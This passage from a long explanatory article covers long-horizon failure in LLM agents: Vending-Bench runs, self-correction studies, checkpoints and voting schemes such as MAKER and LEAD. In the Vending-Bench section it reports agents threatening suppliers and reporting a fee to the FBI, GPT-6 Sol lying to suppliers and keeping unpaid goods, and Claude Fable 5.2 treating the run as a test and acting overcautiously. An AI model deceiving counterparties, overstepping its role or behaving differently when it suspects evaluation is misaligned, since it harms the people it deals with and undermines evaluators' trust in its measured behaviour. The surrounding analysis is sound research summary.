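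Most of the bad runs began with the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day. It told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem, but the agents got sidetracked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, found that the $2 daily fee was still being charged, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then answered hundreds of prompts to continue by declaring the business dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, then sent a supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words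 instead of making them.

A few agents did recover. One running on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared early that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it rechecked the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales.

This pattern looks more like the imitation-learning argument than like a gradual decline. An agent works competently until it misreads something, and from then on almost everything it does is useless. Each new order is another chance to misread a delivery, so even a constant hazard rate would end most long runs this way. Self-conditioning may help explain why so few agents recovered, since an agent's own emergency notices soon filled much of its context. But Backlund and Petersson didn't test this by clearing or rewriting the history.

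Vending-Bench concluded that a full memory was not the cause of the failures. Across the nine models, the day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day on which the 30,000-token memory filled up. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose mean and worst results are identical, as if the averages came from a single run. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't prove that a full memory caused the failures, either. An agent that uses few messages per day takes longer to fill its memory and may also take longer to reach its first serious mistake, so the two dates could move together without one causing the other.

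Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, so a full memory didn't stop it immediately. The models received inputs of 30,000 tokens but could accept 100,000 or more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. The comparison is rough because each setting had only five runs, but it agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that extra context can itself lower accuracy.

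### Vending-Bench scores in 2026

The models in that table are several generations old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the task in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The scaffold has better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is the final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

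OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026, turning its $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs observed that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of degrading performance, but in the first version, all the leading models had sharply cut their daily tool use after about 120 days. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

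The balances are an imperfect measure of coherence. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the record. If the best agents no longer break down during the year, most of this gap must come from poor buying, pricing and bargaining. Dishonesty also affects the scores. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second to Astra with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several machines, makes the general point that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

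Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model had identified the situation as a test and recalled details from the paper on the original benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, paid 40% more than necessary for goods, and had memory problems. Andon Labs thought excessive caution only partly explained the low score.

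### The agents of 2023 and their successors

The 2023 programs were exposed to nearly all of these causes. GPT-4 had learned mostly from human writing, so an agent soon reached situations unlike its training data. AutoGPT's scaffold also fed the model's earlier thoughts and commands back to it. Writing out thoughts probably did little to prevent self-conditioning, since it persisted in the Gemma3 models even when they reasoned step by step. Self-conditioning would explain why many runs ended in repetitive loops, though nobody tested AutoGPT with altered histories.

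Long-context degradation was probably a smaller problem at the time, because an 8,000-token window kept contexts short. But the short window also left information the agent needed out of the prompt, a problem the running-sum test doesn't cover. BabyAGI, which kept returning to the same Windows topics, had too little of its own history in view. Self-conditioning occurs when a model sees too many of its own earlier errors, so a scaffold that shortens the record to avoid it risks making the agent forget.

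Since then, larger models have become much less sensitive to length, and training on results has given models practice with the consequences of their own actions. In the running-sum task, thinking eliminated self-conditioning. The evidence is less direct for agents doing real work, but the steady year-long runs of 2026 would hardly have been possible if error rates still climbed as they did in early 2025. Forgetting has been more persistent. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 had trouble remembering things even though its scaffold gave it tools for notes and reminders.

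## When agents can correct their own mistakes

The fourth premise behind *p*ⁿ is that errors are permanent. AutoGPT's developers evidently hoped the model could correct its errors, since they required it to include self-criticism with every command. Whether self-criticism helps depends on how many errors it fixes and how much correct work it spoils.

### A model of repair

Suppose that an agent reviews each step right after taking it. Let *e* be the chance that the step is wrong before the review, *r* the share of wrong steps that the review repairs, and *b* the share of correct steps that it spoils. A step can be wrong afterwards in two ways. Either it was wrong and the review missed it, or it was right and the review changed it for the worse. The error rate after review is therefore

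*e*′ = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

and the review helps only if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*.

If *e* is 1%, *r* is 90% and *b* is zero, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the 50% step horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693. But *b* is rarely zero. A review that repairs half of all errors stops helping once *b* reaches 2.6% if *e* is 5%, or 0.5% if *e* is 1%. The same review can therefore help a less accurate agent but harm a more accurate one, which has fewer errors to repair and more correct work to spoil.

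*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition by counting answers before and after a review. For the review to break even, *r* has to be 3 times *b* when 75% of the answers start out right, and 19 times *b* when 95% do. At 95%, a review that spoils more than one in 19 correct answers does net harm even if it repairs every error.

The spoiling rate also limits how long a task an agent can complete. Even with perfect repair, the error rate after review is about *b*, so a *b* of 0.5% holds the 50% step horizon to about 140 steps, however accurate the agent was at first. Repeated reviews don't remove this limit. By the formula, they move the error rate towards *b*/(*r* + *b*), which is about 1% if *r* is 50% and *b* is 0.5%. An agent that starts with a lower error rate than that gets worse with every round. The error rate after many reviews is probably higher than the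 formula gives, because the errors that survive one review tend to be harder to repair.

The rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones are not fixed properties of the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading worked solutions from Mistral, a weaker model at this task. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the two models swapped roles, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

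### Noticing, locating and undoing errors

To repair an error, an agent has to notice it, locate it and produce something better. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) splits the repair rate, *r*, into the share of errors that a check detects and the share of detected errors that the model then fixes. It splits the rate of breaking correct answers, *b*, into the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flags and the share of those that the model then ruins. A reviewer that flags few answers has a low *r* and a low *b*, while one that flags many may have a high value of both.

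Errors are harder to find in a long task than in a short answer. In Kinniment and colleagues' phishing run, the agent got stuck on a sign-up form long after the omission that had ruined its work.

Some errors can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person. If one error in ten is irreversible, a review after the action can repair at most 90% of errors, and the step horizon can grow at most about tenfold. A review before the action avoids this limit, but the agent has less information because it hasn't yet seen what the action does.

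### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two methods from March 2023, the month of AutoGPT's release, made self-correction look easy. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent retries a failed task after writing down what went wrong:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which may be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to the model, judges the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on the cause and on what to do differently.
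4. The scaffold resets the environment and starts again, with up to three of the latest notes in the prompt.

In the household game ALFWorld, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but it picked up the mug and then couldn't find the lamp. It wrote in a note that it should have looked for the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over repeated trials, agents that wrote such notes completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than ReAct agents that retried without notes. A crude rule for when to start over was enough. The agent did so after repeating an action with the same result more than three times, or after taking more than 30 actions. But few real projects can signal when a task is complete, as the game could, or undo all of an agent's mistakes with a reset.

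On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched. GPT-4's score rose from 39% to 51%. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. With these tests, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set.

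Shinn and colleagues blamed the drop on weak tests, since 16% of the MBPP programs that passed their tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. That explains why the loop didn't help, but not why it made results worse, because a wrong program that passes would have been wrong without the loop too. False alarms are a likelier cause. Of the MBPP programs that failed their tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval, and each of these false alarms gave the model a reason to change working code.

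They also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and written reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. The last two results each differ from the first by only four problems, but the researchers' explanation for the drop is plausible. They say that without tests the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing.

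*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and revise it for up to four rounds, without outside feedback. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. In mathematics, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good, so *r* and *b* were both close to zero and the loop mostly added computation. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points.

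*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) casts doubt on some of the larger gains too. On some tasks, the score kept rising as sentences or variable names got longer, even when the model had ignored its own feedback.

### Self-correction without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the early success of self-correction to information that a working agent would not have. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. The questions came from benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one version, the scaffold stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. The other tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model had to decide whether to keep its answer without any outside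 signal.

| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers used | No outside signal, round 1 | No outside signal, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping at the correct answer makes *b* zero by design, because the model gets no chance to change it. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that guessed blindly would improve, since every retry is another chance to pick the right option. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without using the correct answers to decide when to stop, its score on CommonSenseQA fell by half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there are often loosely relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it to switch.

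When a model is already accurate, a review has few errors to fix, so spoiling even a small share of the correct answers can lower its score. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first and 183 after one review. Reitich points out that since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones, or 4% to 9%. Repairing all nine errors would have offset a *b* of at most 4.7%.

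Part of Self-Refine's success came from an unclear first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. Self-Refine then prompted the model to identify the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than Self-Refine had reached after revision, and revising them lowered coverage to 75.1%.

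*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion and attributed success to unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. These settings can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues tested two models at zero temperature with a prompt that said the answer might be correct or incorrect, and both still did worse after trying to correct themselves. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points in the first round, which amounted to only seven questions, but Llama 2 lost 18.5 points.

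### Training a model to correct itself

A model that has rarely corrected its own mistakes in training may simply need practice. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each of 500 competition maths problems. Between attempts, they told it that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did. Before the model was trained to correct itself, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

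Training models on examples of good corrections did little to help them correct their own mistakes. As in the imitation-learning problem, the examples contained mistakes from an earlier version of the model. In one experiment, the model got better at fixing those mistakes but worse at fixing its current ones. Models trained on examples also tended to leave their first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, led to the same habit, because a model can get the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer.

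The method that worked, called SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for correct second attempts, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. This prevents it from succeeding just by answering better the first time. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the model gets a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse. An answer checker supplies these rewards during training, but the model can't use it during testing.

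After training, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on its first attempt to 64.4% on its second. In one example, it first calculated that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, then corrected the remainder to 3. Before training, the second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Training therefore improved the effect of the second attempt by 15.6 points, and 14.4 of those came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

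This is still far from what a long task needs. Kumar and colleagues' trained model repaired 14.5% of its errors and spoiled 2.3% of its correct answers, which improves accuracy when 40% of first answers are wrong. If only 1% of steps were wrong at first, the same rates would raise the error rate to about 3.2% and cut the step horizon from 69 to about 22. The model would probably spoil easy steps less often than competition problems, but the calculation shows why a good result on a hard test doesn't carry over to a long chain of easy steps. Kumar and colleagues also trained only one round of correction.

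### Corrections within a single answer

Thinking models often correct themselves in the middle of an answer by writing "Wait", going back and trying something else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested how much this habit matters by placing the same kind of error either in a model's own output or in text from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89.3% with no further training, so the models evidently had the ability to correct these errors but weren't using it. However, the test added the word only to text known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct answer.

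Models may not need training for reasoning to correct their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that even models without such training could recover within the same answer.

This kind of backtracking has an advantage over a separate review because it happens before the agent acts. The model can drop a bad plan before it sends the email. Backtracking lowers *e* in the repair model, and it probably contributed to the long error-free runs of thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. It also leaves fewer mistakes for a later review to find.

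### Newer models without outside help

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the older experiments with five more recent models and found mostly gains. The clearest gains were on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and having the models review their answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions.

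The published shares of repaired and spoiled answers are enough to calculate *r* and *b*. The last column gives the value of *b* at which the review would have broken even. The two MATH rows are from Kumar and colleagues, and the others are from Stav and colleagues.

| Model and test | Wrong before review | Repaired (*r*) | Spoiled (*b*) | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, untrained | 47% | 10% | 30% | 9% |
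| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, after SCoRe | 40% | 15% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 65% | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 66% | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open answers | 19% | 9% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 21% | 68% | 0.5% | 18% |

On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose by about a point, but only because most of its answers were initially wrong. This looks more like guessing again than correction, and it would be disastrous in a chain of mostly correct steps. The results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and for SAT are more encouraging, since *b* was about half a percent. Stav and colleagues did not test whether the reviews worked better than using the same number of calls for fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues did make such a comparison for a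 related method, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers, and found that a plain majority vote did better with the same number of calls.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that weaker models repair a larger share of their errors. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 made 168 errors and repaired 26.8% of them, while DeepSeek's chat model made 30 and repaired 16.7%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer careless slips, which leaves deeper errors such as misreading the problem. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

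The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes GPT-3.5's rate. Stav and colleagues' data are mixed. On the open BBEH questions, the strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors, but on SAT it repaired all of them and the weakest model repaired only half. Even if the pattern holds, it gives no reason to prefer a weaker model, because DeepSeek had 25 errors left after its review and GPT-3.5 had 123. It does make the break-even condition stricter for stronger models. On Li's figures, a review would be worthwhile only if it spoiled fewer than 1.1% of DeepSeek's correct answers, compared with 13.6% for GPT-3.5. Li gave the models only their wrong solutions to correct, so the experiment did not measure how many correct ones they would have spoiled.

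Li also found that noticing an error and repairing it are less closely linked than one would expect. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check and fix them, presumably because it solved the problem again. Giving a model its own guess about where the error was hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li says that this hurt every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

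### Reviews with outside evidence

An external check is a signal from outside the model that shows whether its work is correct. Polat and colleagues tested one on more than 500 chemistry and materials prompts, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. A program extracted each checkable claim from an answer, such as a molecular formula, and compared it with a scientific database. If the two did not match, the program gave the model the database value and asked it to revise. The share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the gain came from the open models, since only 1% of GPT-5.5's formulas were wrong before the check.

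Polat and colleagues found that detection was the bottleneck. Depending on the kind of claim, the check caught 19% to 94% of errors, and the models fixed 80% to 97% of those it caught. The check also supplied the right answer, which explains the high repair rate. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the researchers added a second detector that flagged an answer when repeated attempts disagreed, but did not supply the right one. Detection rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The models often replaced one wrong value with another, and the detector also flagged most of the correct answers. When the models criticised their own formation energies without tools, they corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

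Outside evidence can help even if it doesn't settle which answer is right. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model corrected its own transcripts of recorded speech. Working from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had none, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With access to the recording, it did so in 1% to 2.6%. Some of these rates are based on few error-free transcripts, but the difference is large. The benefit came from leaving correct text alone, as the model repaired slightly fewer of its own errors when it had the recording.

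An external check can also be wrong. In Polat and colleagues' study, a database comparison flagged 116 values of another property, the band gap, as errors. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that differed from the database because it contained theoretical values, which are systematically lower. An agent that trusted this check would have undone correct work, as GPT-4 may have done when it trusted its own faulty tests on MBPP.

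In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still report that intrinsic self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding. Huang and colleagues' stronger finding, that review made every model they tested worse, no longer holds for current models, but whether review helps or hurts, and by how much, still depends on the task.

### Loops that lengthen tasks and loops that add cost

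A correction loop is most likely to help an agent complete longer tasks when the agent makes many errors, checking a step is easier than doing it, the review uses new information such as an error message or a source document, and the mistake can still be undone. Programming often meets all of these conditions, because an agent can run its code, read what went wrong and restore the previous version. Market research, the kind of work people gave AutoGPT, meets few of them. AutoGPT criticised each command in the same answer that issued it, so it couldn't use the command's result. That result could have exposed a mistake at the next step, but agents sometimes misinterpreted such evidence. In Kinniment and colleagues' study, for example, some agents blamed a valid password.

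More rounds of review can make answers worse. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell by 4 points in the first round and by another 2.5 in the second. Most corrections last in a newer method, *BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward checks of maths solutions. It corrected 288 wrong answers, and later rounds undid 27 of those corrections, about one in eleven.

Most of these experiments are too small to settle whether a review is safe for long tasks. If a model reviews 300 correct answers and spoils none, the result is still statistically compatible with a *b* of about 1%, which would limit the 50% step horizon to about 69 steps. To show that a review could support tasks of a thousand steps, researchers would have to test it on more than four thousand correct steps and find that it spoiled none.

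## Splitting tasks, checking each part and voting

A scaffold can also limit the damage from errors without relying on a model's review of its own work. It can save confirmed work, so one mistake doesn't ruin all of it, or run the same step several times and compare the answers. Both methods require splitting the task into parts, which many developers then give to separate agents.

### Checkpoints

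A checkpoint is a saved state, confirmed correct, that an agent can return to after a failure. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the agent's step accuracy is 99%. The probability of a run with no mistakes is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so an agent that starts from the beginning after each failed run needs about 23,000 runs on average. Even if it could abandon each run at the first mistake, it would need about 2.3 million steps on average.

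Now suppose that the scaffold checks the work after every 50 steps and saves it if it is correct. The agent gets through 50 steps without error about 60.5% of the time, so each segment takes 1/0.605, or about 1.65, attempts. The whole task takes about 1,650 steps on average. For *n* steps in segments of *m*, the formula is

Expected steps = *n* / *p*ᵐ

The work now grows exponentially with the length of a segment, but only linearly with the length of the task, so a task twice as long takes twice the work.

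Shorter segments waste less work but require more checks. If each check takes as much work as ten steps, checking after every step brings the total to the equivalent of about 11,100 steps, and checking every 50 steps brings it to about 1,980. Checking about every 27 steps gives the lowest total, about 1,800.

This arithmetic assumes a perfect check at the end of each segment. If the check misses 1% of the faulty segments, the finished task is correct about 88% of the time. If it misses 5%, that falls to about 53%. False alarms do less harm here than in a self-review, because the agent only repeats a segment it had already done correctly. Some faulty work passes even software tests. Shinn and colleagues found that 16% of the solutions that passed their tests on MBPP were wrong, and at that rate a chain of twenty accepted segments would be entirely correct about 3% of the time.

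The scaffold must also be able to restore the saved state, which is easy for files but impossible for emails already sent. And the agent's failures must be partly random, because an agent that fails the same segment every time will never get past it.

### Voting until one answer leads

Where no outside check exists, agreement between separate attempts can take its place. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a rule under which the scaffold keeps asking the model for the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the simplest case, each vote goes to the correct answer with probability *p* and to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*, independently of the other votes. The chance that the correct answer wins then follows in four steps:

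1. The correct answer wins with *a* + *k* votes against *a*, for some number *a*. Any particular order of those votes has probability *p*ᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵃ.
2. Swapping every vote in that order makes the wrong answer win instead, with probability *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵏ.
3. The first of these probabilities is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second, whatever *a* is. Every order in which the correct answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of winning and losing.
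4. One answer wins eventually, so the two totals add up to 1.

P(correct answer wins) = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

The table applies the formula to a task of a million steps with a step accuracy of 99%.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically 0 |
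| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer and adds about one call per step. A lead of four takes about 4.1 calls per step on average. Voting takes more calls as the model gets less accurate. For the same 99% chance of a flawless run, a model with a step accuracy of 90% needs a lead of 9 and about 11 calls per step, and a model at 60% needs a lead of 46 and about 230 calls. Below 50%, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. But if the wrong votes are spread over several answers, the correct one only has to be more common than each of the others.

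The scaffold also has to hold a vote on every step, because two long answers match only if all their steps match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that voting on blocks of *m* steps multiplies the cost by roughly 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. For blocks of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy, the factor is about 23,000, which brings back the cost of restarting from the beginning.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that gives each step to a separate model call and votes on the result. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may not place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, reasoning models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their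 success rate fell to zero as more were added.

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without training for reasoning, and treated every move as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the position that results.
2. The scaffold discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
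3. It keeps asking until one answer leads by three votes, then passes the winning position to the next call.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With short answers, the model's error rate was around one in a thousand, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run with a lead of three votes, which suggests that the result was not luck, even though it came from a single run.

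The researchers projected the cost of the whole run from a small sample of steps and chose gpt-4.1-mini, which was projected to be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models. At the prices of more capable reasoning models, a million steps would have cost more even without a single error. MAKER still needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. The shortest answers in the first round of voting were 256 tokens long, so the run probably produced 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle, but they wanted to measure how long a model could follow instructions without a mistake.

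The strategy in the prompt was essential to this result. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. Under this rule, each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so a call needs no further history. Every position has exactly one correct answer, so the scaffold can count votes by exact match. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure step accuracy in advance and work out how large a lead they needed. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the project, describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

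A market-research project has none of these properties. Two good search queries can have no words in common, and nobody can list the steps beforehand. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model also split the problems and vote on how to split them. With enough votes, it solved every problem in a set of five-digit multiplications and about 95% of a six-digit set. But a multiplication problem has a single right answer and well-known ways to break it down.

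The result also depended on mistakes being mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. If errors had been independent over the full million moves, the first two votes would both have been wrong at only one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the scaffold accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the reasoning became confused early on and then kept repeating itself. Such answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but doing so reduced the number of steps at which several votes were wrong.

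Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. Disk 2 was at the top of one peg and disk 14 at the bottom, but the wrong answers treated disk 14 as the top one, apparently because it came first in the written list. Two groups of answers made this mistake but wrote down the new position differently, which split the votes for wrong answers. The correct answer eventually won, but it would lose at a step where most answers were wrong in the same way.

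### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

A single step of that kind can make a long task fail. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the correct one only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers this to 16%. The whole run can't succeed more often than this step does, however reliable the other steps are.

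Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping, the puzzle about swapping two blocks of pieces. As in MAKER's test, the prompt contained the strategy, and the model made one move per call. The models made most of their mistakes when writing out the new board, a list with an R for each red piece and a B for each blue one, rather than when choosing a move. At the hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one R from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy, and o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% at any step with up to 12 disks. Numbering the checkers might remove much of the problem, but the researchers left that for later work.

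They argue that very fine splitting creates a "no-recovery bottleneck". A call that receives only the current position has no way of knowing that an earlier call dropped a piece, so it continues from the faulty board. Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a slightly wider view at difficult moves:

1. The scaffold asks for the next move in several separate calls, usually as many as there are pieces on each side. If all the answers agree, it accepts them.
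2. If they disagree, it asks for forecasts of the next eight moves. Some start from the current position and others from the position one move earlier.
3. It discards any forecast that contradicts the move already made.
4. Each remaining forecast counts as a vote on the next move, and voting stops when one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier helps because a step's difficulty can depend on the starting position. At one move of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2's forecasts were right half the time when they began at that move, 74% of the time when they began one move earlier, and every time when they began two moves earlier.

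The table compares success rates for some of the puzzles, mostly over 50 runs each.

| Model and pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
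| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the shorter 255-move puzzle, a difference that is hard to explain by length. The model evidently could not get a few moves in the 255-move puzzle right even when it took them one at a time, and more voting could not fix that.

LEAD never revises a move it has accepted, so it can prevent errors but not recover from them. It also misses a mistake when all the first answers agree on it. This happened so often in GPT-5.2's 17-piece puzzle that the researchers raised the number of first answers to 70. A solution then used about 43.5 million tokens (some 135,000 per move), compared with 2.1 million for plain voting. For Qwen3 at 14 pieces, plain voting used fewer tokens and succeeded more often. Different models struggled with different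 moves, which suggests that a vote among several models might get past some of the hard steps with fewer tokens.

### Why teams of agents fail

In MAKER, the scaffold passes a position from one call to the next in a fixed format, so the calls never communicate freely. In most multi-agent systems, one agent writes instructions for another in ordinary language and later reads its report. Kinniment and colleagues' phishing run failed because of an omission in instructions like these.

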